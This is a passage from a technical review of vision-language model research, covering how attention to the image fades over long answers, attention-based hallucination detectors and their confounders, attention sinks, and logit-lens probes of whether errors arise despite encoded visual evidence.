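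They then divided each caption into 20 equal parts and compared the first with the last. The share fell by 53% in InternVL3, 80% in LLaVA-OneVision, and amounts in between in five other models. These are relative drops, so a share of 40% that falls by 80% ends at 8%. The share fell least, by 26%, in InstructBLIP, which condenses the picture into only 32 image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, between 91.1% and 99.5% of heads gave the image less attention in the last part of the caption than in the first.

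The curve is similar when models reason step by step. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026, *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*) had eight models of 2 to 38 billion parameters answer questions this way. On all four image benchmarks, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own earlier words rose. The decline remained when they took only the highest attention value across all layers and heads for each token. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, found the same decline in the larger QVQ-72B-Preview.

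Attention to the image can rise briefly even when it falls on average. According to *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), the occasional late peaks in attention still land on the right parts of the picture, and *KVCapsule* (2026) shows that image tokens that have lost attention can regain it later in the answer.

### Part of the decline is arithmetic

Attention weights sum to one, so every new word competes with the image for a share. Suppose that 576 image tokens each have a weight of 1 before normalisation, and that 50 text tokens each have a weight of 4. The model then writes 500 more tokens of weight 4:

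$$\frac{576}{576 + 50 \times 4} = 74\% \qquad\qquad \frac{576}{576 + 550 \times 4} = 21\%$$

The image's share has dropped by 72%, even though every token has kept the same weight relative to the others. This drop is within the range Yang and colleagues measured.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Visual Memory*, turn this into a theorem. If the image tokens' combined weight never exceeds some limit $\beta$, and the average weight of a text token never falls below some $\mu$, then after $t$ text tokens

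$$S_t \le \frac{\beta}{\beta + \mu t}$$

so the share must eventually shrink at least as fast as $1/t$. They tested the prediction by having Qwen3-VL-8B describe photographs in extreme detail, as if to a painter who could not see them. The share did fall roughly as $1/t$ at first. It then levelled off, with the text outweighing the image by nearly a hundred to one. The levelling off means that the theorem's second condition fails in long answers, presumably because the model gives very little weight to text it wrote long ago.

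Token counts don't fully explain the drop. InstructBLIP uses only 32 image tokens, so with the same weights as above, its share would have fallen from 14% to 1.4%, a drop of 90%. Instead, it had the smallest drop of the eight models. Each of its image tokens may get much more weight, or its captions may have been shorter.

A better check is to compare attention to the image with attention to the prompt's words, which also stay fixed in length as the answer grows. If new text were only diluting attention, both would fall in the same proportion. Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026), in *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, made this comparison in a version of Gemma 4 31B that they had trained to convert charts into lists of data points. Attention to the image fell over the output in all 50 real charts they examined, and it fell relative to the prompt's words in 38 of them. So dilution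 is part of the cause, but in most charts the model also shifted attention away from the image.

Even the automatic part of the decline could make answers worse. An attention head passes on a weighted mixture, and in the example above the image's share of that mixture shrinks from 74% to 21% even if nothing else changes. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether this loss affects answers.

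### Taking the image away halfway through

Sun and colleagues tested QVQ-72B-Preview on math problems with pictures, excluding the 30.9% that it could answer from the text alone. They let the model reason normally and cut each chain of reasoning into eight equal parts. Then they gave it the first few parts without the image and had it finish. Accuracy was 43.1% with the image throughout and 40.9% when the image was removed halfway through. Removing the image early on lowered accuracy by about 20%.

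The researchers call this "visual forgetting" and conclude that the model relies too much on its own text. But the model may have already copied the information it needed from the image into that text, which would explain the result just as well. In a geometry problem, the first half of the reasoning usually states the lengths and angles, and the second half calculates with them. The model had to continue from its earlier words without the image, so those words were evidently enough for nearly all the questions it could solve.

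Sammani and Deligiannis ran a less drastic version of the test. A model stores the keys and values of all earlier positions so that it doesn't have to recompute them. At a chosen step, they deleted the keys and values of every image token in every layer but kept those of the text, which the model had computed while it still had access to the image. Information about the image could therefore remain in the text's keys and values as well as in the words themselves. The table averages their results over the eight models.

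| Benchmark | Accuracy with image throughout (%) | Points lost, image removed at token 50 | At token 100 | At token 200 | At token 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista (visual logic) | 45.6 | 12.3 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| WeMath (mathematics) | 67.9 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| MMStar (mixed) | 65.5 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| HallusionBench (illusions and misleading images) | 71.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

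Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that models hardly need the image after about 200 tokens. Removing the image at that point lowers scores only slightly, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because many answers had already ended. On HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-4B's answers average 109 tokens, so removing the image at token 200 changes nothing for most of them. The result at token 50 is stronger evidence on that benchmark, because most answers were still in progress and the models lost less than a point.

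Results are mixed for longer answers. Removing the image at token 300 lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on LogicVista from 51.6% to 47.5% and affected at least a quarter of its answers. Qwen3-VL-2B lost only 0.2 points, though about as many of its answers were affected. *Don't Blink* (2026) argues that whether fading attention matters depends on whether the task requires going back to the image. The attention curve also doesn't show when the image stops being useful. Attention peaked in the first few tens of tokens, but removing the image at token 100 still lowered accuracy on LogicVista by 6.4 points.

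These experiments can't distinguish forgetting from copying. Under both explanations, the model no longer takes much from the image late in its answer, so removing the image then should do little damage. The explanations differ on whether the model would do better if it used the image again.

### Longer reasoning and worse perception

If models stop using the image as their answers get longer, long reasoning should hurt most on questions that mainly test perception. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. On five benchmarks of perception and hallucination, every reasoning model did worse than its base model. The reasoning models also gave less attention to the image and more to the instructions.

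That comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the extra training, which may itself have damaged perception. So Liu and colleagues also varied the length within a single model. They took the difference between the model's average internal states in long and short chains of reasoning, then added a multiple of it to the internal states as the model reasoned, which made the chains longer or shorter. As length increased, accuracy generally rose and then fell, and the best length was greater for mathematics than for perception. To score models on both, they plotted reasoning accuracy against perception accuracy as the length varied and took the area under the curve, which they call RH-AUC. The nine models they list score between 0.46 and 0.63.

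In one condition, the researchers left the reasoning empty, and the models did worse on perception than they did with reasoning of normal length. This is hard to explain if text simply crowds out the image, because there was hardly any text to compete with it.

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, stopped three 7-billion-parameter reasoning models at various points in their reasoning and had them answer immediately. On MMStar and HallusionBench, accuracy peaked partway through and then fell by more than two percentage points. GPT-5 classified the wrong answers of one model, Vision-R1, attributing 55% to perception errors and 33% to logic errors. Stopping the model earlier eliminated 32% of the perception errors. This count is generous because it includes every question the model got right at any earlier stopping point, and a model that wavers between multiple-choice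 options will sometimes land on the right one by luck.

### Showing the image again

Tian and colleagues also tried two remedies. Visual replay inserts a smaller copy of the image at four points in the reasoning. The focus prompt inserts a sentence such as "I have to look back" into the model's own text at similar points. Both immediately raised attention to the image.

The gains in accuracy were small. Averaged over four benchmarks, replay raised VLAA-Thinker from 49.1 to 50.6% and Vision-R1 from 50.4 to 51.7%. The focus prompt raised them to 49.7 and 51.0%. Tian and colleagues take this as evidence that forgetting is the fundamental limit on visual reasoning, but a gain of about 1.5 points is too small to support that claim. If the models had forgotten much of what they needed, seeing the picture four more times should have helped more.

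The largest gains from replay were 3.2 points for VLAA-Thinker on MMStar and 2.3 for Vision-R1 on HallusionBench, while both models gained less than one point on WeMath. MMStar and HallusionBench are also the benchmarks on which Sammani and Deligiannis could remove the image earliest without much loss. Removing the image tests how much a model still uses it, whereas replay tests whether the model could have used it more. The two studies used different models, but together their results suggest some real forgetting on perceptual questions and mostly copying in mathematics.

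More images don't always help. In *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026), a model continued from the first steps of a correct solution to a counting problem, with or without the pictures that accompanied those steps. After three steps, it scored 64% with the pictures and 56% without them. After seven, it scored 60% with them and 66% without. The percentages are all even, so the test may have had only about 50 questions. The pattern still fits the idea that the model copies from the text, since the pictures add less when the text contains more of the correct solution.

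Models can also learn to depend on visual input that arrives late in the context. *Visual Scaffolding* (2026) tests a model that requests pieces of the image while it reasons. Replacing the requested pieces with others from the same image cut its counting accuracy from 55.5% to 2.4%, even though the original image was still in the input. So a long context does not in itself prevent image tokens from determining the answer.

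### Changing the picture behind the text

Changing the image partway through a model's reasoning tests more directly whether the model looks at it again. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) made 800 pairs of similar images with different correct answers to the same question. They had a model reason about the first image, then swapped in the second, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning, and let it continue. After the swap, the model's only information about the first image was the text it had already written.

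All 15 open models were less accurate than when they saw only the second image. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 34.1%, and it dropped steadily as the researchers kept more of the old reasoning. Models trained for long reasoning lost more accuracy. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 points, compared with 17.9 for the ordinary version.

A model that had copied everything from the image into its reasoning and then relied on that text would fail in the same way, so the failure doesn't prove forgetting. Relying on the text is also usually reasonable, since images don't normally change in the middle of an answer. But when the researchers replaced the model's own "let me check" with a user instruction to re-examine the image, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking now scored 85.4%, with the same old reasoning still in its context. The long text had therefore not made the image unreadable.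 By default the model didn't go back to the image, even after writing that it would, so its own "check" is unlikely to correct a mistaken first reading.

Attention to the image is part of the cause. It rose about twice as much after the user's instruction as after the model's own sentence. When Shi and colleagues doubled the attention weights on image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, accuracy after the swap rose from 36.6% to 54.8%, about halfway to the 76.0% the model reached without the old reasoning.

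### When the model can't copy in advance

The clearest test of forgetting is a task in which the model's earlier output doesn't help it continue. Goel and colleagues had five models, two of them closed (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5), list every point in a scatter plot, which required reading each new pair of coordinates from the image. On real charts, the share of listed points that matched an actual marker was 10 to 22 percentage points lower in the last quarter of the output than in the first. Some of that drop reflects incomplete annotation, but on computer-made charts with every point recorded, the drop was still 5 to 9 percentage points.

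Models list points from left to right, so the right side might just have been harder to read. To check, the researchers mirrored the charts, which moved the same points from the end of the output to the beginning. In charts with a single data series, accuracy on the same points was 5.8 to 23.9 percentage points lower when the model wrote them late, and all five models showed the effect. Copying can't explain this, since the model had no earlier record of those points to copy.

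Dilution doesn't explain the decline well either. The researchers gave their trained Gemma model between 20 and 200 correct, prewritten points and had it continue the list. A longer list takes attention from the image just as the model's own output does, yet the accuracy of the next 50 points didn't change significantly with the list's length. The decline seems to come more from early errors in the model's own output leading to later ones than from the amount of text after the image.

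## Do hallucinated words receive less attention to the image?

Early results showed models paying less attention to the image when they produced hallucinated words, but the difference largely disappears in fairer comparisons. A causal link seemed plausible because attention to the image declines as a caption goes on, and hallucinated objects tend to come late in captions. A model that pays too little attention to the image may name whatever its language prior suggests. If so, a simple measurement of attention could flag hallucinations as they happen.

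### The original evidence

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 COCO photographs and checked the objects it named against the annotations. This gave them 4,397 real objects and 1,842 hallucinated ones. For each object word, they measured the visual attention ratio (VAR), which is the visual attention share in a single head $h$ of a single layer $\ell$. For the word at step $t$, it is

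$$\text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}_t = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{tj}$$

They averaged this over the $H$ heads and summed it over layers 5 to 18 to get the summed visual attention ratio (SVAR):

$$\text{SVAR}_t = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{\ell=5}^{18} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}_t$$

Jiang and colleagues chose these layers partly by applying the logit lens to the image tokens instead of the answer position. Attention to the image was high throughout layers 5 to 26, but the lens's words matched the image patches only from layer 19. They concluded that an object word collects visual information in layers 5 to 18 and that the model interprets this information in layers 19 to 26. On this account, a hallucination can start when the word collects too little visual information.

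Real objects had a higher average than hallucinated ones in all four models tested. Dividing each sum by its number of layers gives the average share per layer.

| Model | Layers summed | SVAR, real objects | SVAR, hallucinated objects | Average share per layer, real and hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5–18 | 1.70 | 1.25 | 12.1% and 8.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5–18 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 10.7% and 7.6% |
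| Shikra-7B | 3–13 | 5.86 | 5.43 | 53.3% and 49.4% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 3–14 | 2.25 | 1.67 | 18.8% and 13.9% |

SVAR reached an AUROC of 0.74 as a detector for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The difference in averages was too large to be chance ($p \approx 10^{-213}$). But a significance test can't show what causes a difference, and this one didn't account for where each word appeared in the caption.

Jiang and colleagues also raised the attention scores on image tokens. When they did this in layers 5 to 18, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 53% to 25%, while a similar change in layers 19 to 26 left it at 53%. So more attention to the image can help, but this doesn't show that hallucinated words had been getting less of it than real ones, since the increase could help even if both had been getting the same amount.

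### Late words and Simpson's paradox

In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) re-examined layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B using 5,000 COCO photographs, but compared words at the same position in the caption. At most positions, attention to the image was as high for hallucinated words as for correct words, or higher. But when the researchers pooled all positions, attention was higher for correct words, as in the earlier study.

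Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Some invented numbers show how it works:

| | Attention, early words | Attention, late words | Share of words that come early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct words | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated words | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

Hallucinated words get more attention in both columns. Their average is still much lower, because most of them come late, when every word gets less. In general, the average attention $A$ for a class of words $y$ (correct or hallucinated) is

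$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid y] = \sum_t p(t \mid y)\, \mathbb{E}[A \mid y, t]$$

Here $p(t \mid y)$ is how often words of class $y$ appear at position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}[A \mid y, t]$ is the average attention they get there. The pooled averages can differ because of either term.

Although attention to the image is low late in a caption, comparing words at the same position can still test whether low attention causes hallucinations, because attention also varies among those words. If it did cause them, the hallucinated words at a given position should receive less attention than the correct ones, and at most positions they don't. So something else probably makes late words more likely to be hallucinated. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, suggest that the model starts to infer further objects from those it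 has already named. They also found that word position alone detects hallucinations almost as well as SVAR does, with an average AUROC over six models of 0.797, compared with 0.813 for SVAR.

Repetition also distorts the comparison. When a caption mentions a dog for the second time, the model can take the word from its own text, and Zohrabi and colleagues found that models attend less to the image at repeated mentions than at first mentions. Models often repeat correct objects but usually mention a hallucinated object only once. Suppose that at some position, attention to the image is 0.14 for first mentions and 0.08 for repeats, whether or not the object is real. If 90% of the hallucinated words there are first mentions, but only half of the correct ones are, the average is 0.134 for hallucinated words and 0.110 for correct ones, only because fewer of the hallucinated words are repeats.

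The two confounders therefore have opposite effects, with position inflating the measured attention to the image for correct words and repetition inflating it for hallucinated words. When the researchers compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between correct and hallucinated words largely disappeared.

The pattern also depends on the layer. In the first ten layers, attention to the image fell quickly over the caption and hardly differed between correct and hallucinated first mentions. In the last ten layers, it stayed fairly stable and was sometimes higher for hallucinated words than for correct ones.

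### Attention sinks

Another problem with measuring the amount of attention is that much of it can go to image tokens that contribute almost nothing. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that in LLaVA-1.5-7B the same few image tokens, mostly in the background, drew large attention weights whether the word was "knife" or "cup". They call these tokens visual attention sinks, after the attention sinks in language models, where the first token and some punctuation marks attract weight whatever the text is about. The visual sinks have extreme values in the same two dimensions of the residual stream as the first token.

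A sink can have a large attention weight but little effect if its value vector is small. A token with a weight of 0.40 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.04, less than a token with a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 1. A head with nothing to retrieve must still put its weight somewhere, and sinks may exist because putting it on a token with a tiny value vector changes the output least. When Kang and colleagues blocked attention to the visual sinks, the model's performance hardly changed, but blocking attention to the same number of random image tokens lowered it considerably.

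Newer models also have sinks. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times its equal share of the attention within the image. In seven of the ten models, sinks held between 24% and 81% of that attention at the layer where they were strongest. The key vectors of these sinks point in nearly the same direction as the key of the language model's own text sink. Giving that key to eight random image tokens turned them into sinks that drew more than 90% of the attention within the image.

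In four of the models, the researchers then edited the sinks' keys to remove this resemblance. The freed attention went back to the text sink instead of spreading over the image, and accuracy changed by at most three points. Before the edit, the sinks held 29 to 77% of the attention to the image but supplied only 3 to 16% of the attention output.

VAR counts weight on these tokens as attention to the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the edit raised the text sink's share of the question's attention from 57% to 67%, and 99% of the answers stayed the same. VAR measured on the unedited model would therefore have included attention to the image that made practically no difference to the answers.

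But some sinks carry information. Most layers of the Gemma-4 models attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, which often excludes the text sink. Some image tokens then act as sinks instead, but their value vectors are of ordinary size, and removing these tokens changes the output. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, found another exception in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where some sinks originate in the vision encoder and others in the language model. Both kinds draw seven to eight times as much attention per token as ordinary image tokens. The encoder's sinks seem to summarise the picture, since in photographs of cats they often decode to "cat". The model did well on questions about simple scenes as a whole when these sinks were its only visual input, but removing them improved its answers to questions about details in complex images. Kang and colleagues may have missed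 these sinks in their blocking test because they looked for extreme values in the two dimensions typical of the language model's sinks, and the encoder's sinks have extreme values in other dimensions.

Zohrabi and colleagues raise the possibility that sinks help explain why the model attends to the image as much for hallucinated words as for correct ones, since part of the attention goes to the same few tokens whatever the word. Their measure may be especially sensitive to sinks because they averaged attention over the 20 most attended patches rather than summing it over the whole image. A difference between correct and hallucinated words might reappear if the sinks were excluded.

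### Equal attention to different evidence

The contents of the attended patches might separate real from hallucinated objects, even if the amount of attention doesn't. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO photographs and tracked how much each object word attended to the image and to text across the model's 32 layers. Object words attend strongly to both in the first two layers, mostly to text in layers 3 to 19, mostly to the image in layers 20 to 27, and mostly to text again in the last five. Words that don't name objects attend little to the image after the first two layers.

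In layers 20 to 27, where attention to the image peaks, it did not differ systematically between real and hallucinated objects. The comparison did not match words by position, but that probably matters less here than in layers 5 to 18, because attention in late layers stays fairly stable throughout the caption. This may also explain why Jiang and colleagues found a difference in the layers they studied and Wang and colleagues found none in theirs.

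The researchers then applied the logit lens to the image tokens that received the most attention in layers 20 to 27. When the model correctly named a suitcase, the attended patches decoded to fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it named a cell phone that wasn't there, it had attended to a blurry patch on the ground, which did not decode to "cell phone" or anything similar.

To test whether such patches cause the hallucination, Wang and colleagues masked them in the photograph and had the model write a new description. The hallucinated word disappeared in about two thirds of the cases, which they call visual uncertainty. For example, a round, ceramic-looking area had led the model to write "bowl". In the other third, the word remained and the attention moved elsewhere, which they attribute to a contextual prior. A model describing a kitchen may add a microwave because kitchens usually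 have one. In these cases, the attended patches often decoded to objects that were in the picture, but the model still named the expected object.

The two-to-one ratio is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. Any change to the picture can change the new description, so masking random patches might also have removed some of the words. A photograph may also contain two bowl-like shapes. If the model attends to the second when the first is masked, the word survives and counts as an effect of the contextual prior, even though the cause is visual.

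### A detector that reads the attended patches

Wang and colleagues used the mismatch to build a detector, the Logit-Lens Consistency Check. It treats a word as an object if the word's average attention to the image in layers 20 to 27 exceeds 0.15. It then decodes the three image tokens that receive the most attention and flags the word as a hallucination if the results are not similar enough to it in meaning. The comparison accepts synonyms, so "vehicle" can support "car".

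They compared the check with SVAR and two other detectors, internal confidence and an uncertainty score, on LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 500 photographs. Internal confidence applies the lens to all image tokens to look for the word anywhere in the picture, while the uncertainty score uses the model's output probabilities. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
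|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-Lens Consistency Check | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SVAR | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Internal confidence | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Uncertainty score | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The advantage over internal confidence suggests that knowing which patches the model attended to helps, because both detectors read image tokens with the lens. However, the detectors also use different layers, and the test covers only one older model and has no token position baseline.

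The remedy depends on the result of the masking test. If the word disappears from the new description, the system keeps that description. If the word persists, the system writes the text again and adds evidence from the image at each step. It decodes the most attended image token into logits $z^{\text{vis}}$ and mixes them with the logits $z^{\text{mask}}$ that the model produces for the masked picture:

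$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big((1-\lambda)\, z^{\text{vis}} + \lambda\, z^{\text{mask}}\big)$$

A smaller $\lambda$ gives the patch's decoded output more influence. The next table shows the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object. PAI, an earlier method, amplifies attention to image tokens and contrasts the model's predictions with those it makes without the image.

| Model | Ordinary captions | PAI | Consistency check and remedies |
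|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.8 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.8 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| Shikra-7B | 58.4 | 37.9 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.4 | 24.7 | 24.0 |

The improvement doesn't seem to come from describing less of the image. On the AMBER benchmark, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses that contained a hallucination fell from 32.0% to 14.7%, while the share of annotated objects the model mentioned stayed at 51%.

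Wang and colleagues conclude that insufficient attention to the image does not cause object hallucination, but their own comparison makes this hard to accept in full. PAI does nearly as well on three of the four models without checking what any patch contains, and half of its method is amplifying attention. Models may attend to the image as much for hallucinated words as for real ones, but less than would be ideal for both.

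### Amount, location and content

The total amount of attention is thus weak evidence about any particular word. It separates object words from other words, but a low value on a late word is normal. The pattern across individual heads is more useful. When Jiang and colleagues gave a small classifier the separate ratios for every head in layers 5 to 18, its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.74 for the sum. Although that classifier might only have learned to recognise late words, the heads must carry some information that word position and repetition do not. The detector that Zohrabi and colleagues trained already had both among its inputs, and its AUROC still fell from 0.935 to 0.828 when they replaced the attention features with noise.

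Where a model attends can show which part of the image it is drawing on, if the sinks are removed first. Zhang and colleagues used attention maps from Qwen3-VL-8B to crop the region relevant to a question. Crops based on the raw maps missed the relevant object 78% of the time, compared with 10% after the sinks were removed.

It is less clear whether the location of attention can reveal a hallucination. Jiang and colleagues show examples in which different heads attend to the same real bus but to different objects when the model hallucinates people. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) similarly finds, across three models and 4,000 COCO images, that attention is more spread out for hallucinated words and that the model's internal states for those words don't match any image patch well. But Wang and colleagues show an example in which attention is as concentrated on one region for a hallucinated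 bowl as for a real chair. Both can be true, because attention can concentrate on a shape that the model mistakes for a bowl. When the model adds a microwave from language priors alone, there is no such shape for attention to concentrate on.

The content of the attended patches is the most direct evidence of whether the image supports a word, but the logit lens can miss evidence, and about a fifth of the words that the consistency check flags are correct. A match also doesn't prove that the word came from the patch. A model may write "oven" because it has just written "kitchen", even while it attends to the real oven. Testing this requires covering the oven in the image and checking whether the model still writes the word.

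## When the model is wrong, was the visual evidence missing or unused?

When a model wrongly answers a question about a simple property of a clearly visible object, such as its colour, it usually still contains evidence for the right answer. When the question is about a small detail, the model often lacks that evidence in a form it can use. Both findings come from open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and depend on what counts as evidence.

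### Reading words from image tokens

Researchers can look for the evidence by applying the logit lens to the image tokens. In models such as LLaVA, these tokens can't attend to the question, so the lens's output for them depends only on the image and the language model's associations with it.

It isn't obvious that this should work, because training usually doesn't ask the model to predict a word at the image positions. Yet Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, found that the patches showing an object tend to give its name a higher probability. They define the model's internal confidence in an object $o$ as the highest probability $p_i^{(\ell)}(o)$ that the lens gives it at any image token $i$ and any layer $\ell$:

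$$c_o = \max_{\ell,\, i}\; p_i^{(\ell)}(o)$$

If the object's name has several tokens, they use the most probable one. They computed this confidence for the 80 COCO categories on 5,000 photographs, with the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Confidence was generally higher for objects in the photograph than for absent ones. In LLaVA, where each image token corresponds to a patch, the patches with the highest confidence also traced the object's outline about as well as specialised segmentation methods that had no training on those categories.

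In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the score is the maximum of 18,432 probabilities (576 tokens across 32 layers), so a single patch can determine it. One round lamp may be enough to produce high confidence in "ball". Low confidence is also ambiguous, because the probabilities of all words must sum to one. If a patch shows a cup on a table and "table" gets most of the probability, little remains for "cup".

### Patches that decode to commas

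Some patches don't decode to an object. In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) show examples from four pictures of patches that decoded, in the last few layers, to a punctuation mark or a function word such as "a", "in" or "by". The researchers then found the main directions in which the vectors of ordinary caption text vary, and removed the strongest of these from the image tokens. Patches that had decoded to "a" and "by" now decoded to "doorway" and "refrigerator". Linear classifiers for the COCO categories also did better on the edited tokens throughout the network.

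Saini and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language overshadow the visual evidence. The examples show that the evidence was still in the vector, since subtracting a few directions recovered it. The commas may also have a more mundane explanation. The last layers of a language model prepare to predict the next token, and at an image position, where no word naturally follows, the output head may default to common tokens. We can't infer from a comma at layer 27 what attention heads at later positions could retrieve from that patch.

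How many image tokens seem interpretable depends heavily on the lens used. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared image tokens with the internal states that the language model produces for words in about three million captions. For example, a patch of a tall building might match the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. GPT-5 judged 68% of image tokens interpretable with this method and 24% with the logit lens, averaged over 15 models and several layers. The standard was lenient, since only one of five suggested words had to fit something in the picture, but it was the same for both methods. Treating unreadable patches as empty will therefore overestimate how often the visual evidence is missing.

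### The same encoding behind "blue" and "yellow"

Conflict images allow a direct comparison. If a model says "yellow" because it saw the blue banana poorly, its internal states should register the blue less strongly than when it answers correctly. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested this by running each model on the recoloured object and on the normal one, and measuring the distance between the two internal states:

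$$D = \lVert h_{\text{blue}} - h_{\text{yellow}} \rVert_2$$

They took the measurement shortly before the layer where the image's answer typically overtakes the prior's. Across the ten models, the average distance when the image won was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average when the prior won. The difference was not significant in six models, and in three of the other four the distance was larger when the prior won. Only LLaVA-1.5-7B fits the poor-vision account, with an average distance of 32.0 when the image won and 26.8 when the prior won.

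Linear probes gave the same result. In seven of the models, the probes' average confidence in the image's colour about a tenth of the way through the model differed by at most 0.022 between right and wrong answers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B it was 0.653 for right answers and 0.650 for wrong ones. Encoding strength predicted whether a model would follow the image with an AUROC of 0.528, close to chance.

That last figure pools 3,451 cases from seven models whose typical distances differ by a factor of up to 47, so it may partly reflect differences between models. Comparisons within each model are better evidence. The researchers also report that the gap between the two logits at the last layer, unlike encoding strength, predicts how often a model follows the image (rank correlation 0.847). But they count the image as winning whenever its logit is higher at that layer, so the gap predicts success almost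 by definition. Finding where the decision happens requires interventions such as activation patching.

The probes may also have detected only features that correlate with the colour, rather than the colour itself. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues concede that probes trained on specific attribute labels would better distinguish the two. The images are visually simple, since each shows recoloured objects on a white background. The experiment is good evidence that a model can encode a colour and then answer from its prior, but it doesn't show how many errors on ordinary photographs arise this way.

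### Attention on the right region

For more ordinary questions, *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which people had marked the part of each image that contains the evidence for the answer. It compared the average attention per image token inside and outside the marked region in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. In the deeper layers, tokens inside the region received much more attention, even when the model answered incorrectly. In one example, a model attended to the right place but mentioned a "nano receiver", probably because the phrase often appears near the brand name Logitech in text.

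"Seeing" is too strong a word for this, because a model can attend to a licence plate and still misread it when the plate covers only two image tokens. The marked regions may also contain the most conspicuous things in the pictures, which could draw attention whatever the question. Asking a different question about the same picture would help test for this. Still, the result is evidence against the explanation that the model usually attends to the wrong part of the image when it makes an error.

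### Estimating how many errors had evidence behind them

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to estimate the share of errors in which the model had encoded the evidence. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of one object in a photograph and gave them a list of possible answers. The 6,074 photographs come from Visual Attributes in the Wild (VAW), a collection in which annotators marked objects and their attributes.

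Their probe, VELens, applies the logit lens to the image tokens inside the object's box. It then checks how the correct word ranks against its rivals:

$$s_i^{(\ell)} = \text{share of rival words that rank below the correct word}$$

If a traffic light is red and "red" ranks above eight of the ten other colours, the score is 0.8. Using ranks avoids one weakness of internal confidence, because "red" only has to be more likely than "blue" at that patch, not likely overall. VELens averages the scores over the box at each layer, and a logistic regression combines the layer averages into a yes-or-no prediction. A second classifier checks whether the model has located the object. An error counts as unused evidence only if both classifiers output yes.

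On labelled examples, the best combination of classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. For colour in LLaVA, VELens scored 0.97, compared with 0.79 for internal confidence. The method found evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

A probe makes mistakes, so these percentages could be too high or too low. Veikherman and colleagues derive bounds by running the probe on altered versions of the same images. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors with encoded evidence, and $d$ the share in which the probe finds it. Let $d_+$ be the share after highlighting the object (they blur everything around it), and $d_-$ the share after obscuring the object with noise. Then

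$$1 - \frac{1-d}{1-d_-} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{d}{d_+}$$

Suppose the probe finds evidence in 80% of errors, in 95% after highlighting and in 20% after obscuring:

$$1 - \frac{0.20}{0.80} = 75\% \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{0.80}{0.95} \approx 84\%$$

The proof is short. When the probe says no, either the evidence was there and the probe missed it, or the evidence was absent and the probe was right. Leaving out the misses gives

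$$1-d \;\ge\; P(\text{no} \mid \text{absent})\,(1-\mu) \;\ge\; (1-d_-)(1-\mu)$$

and rearranging gives the lower bound. In the same way, leaving out the false alarms gives $d \ge P(\text{yes} \mid \text{encoded})\,\mu \ge d_+\,\mu$, and so the upper bound.

The last step in each chain assumes that the probe rejects truly absent evidence at least as often as it rejects obscured objects, and that it detects truly encoded evidence at least as often as it detects highlighted objects.

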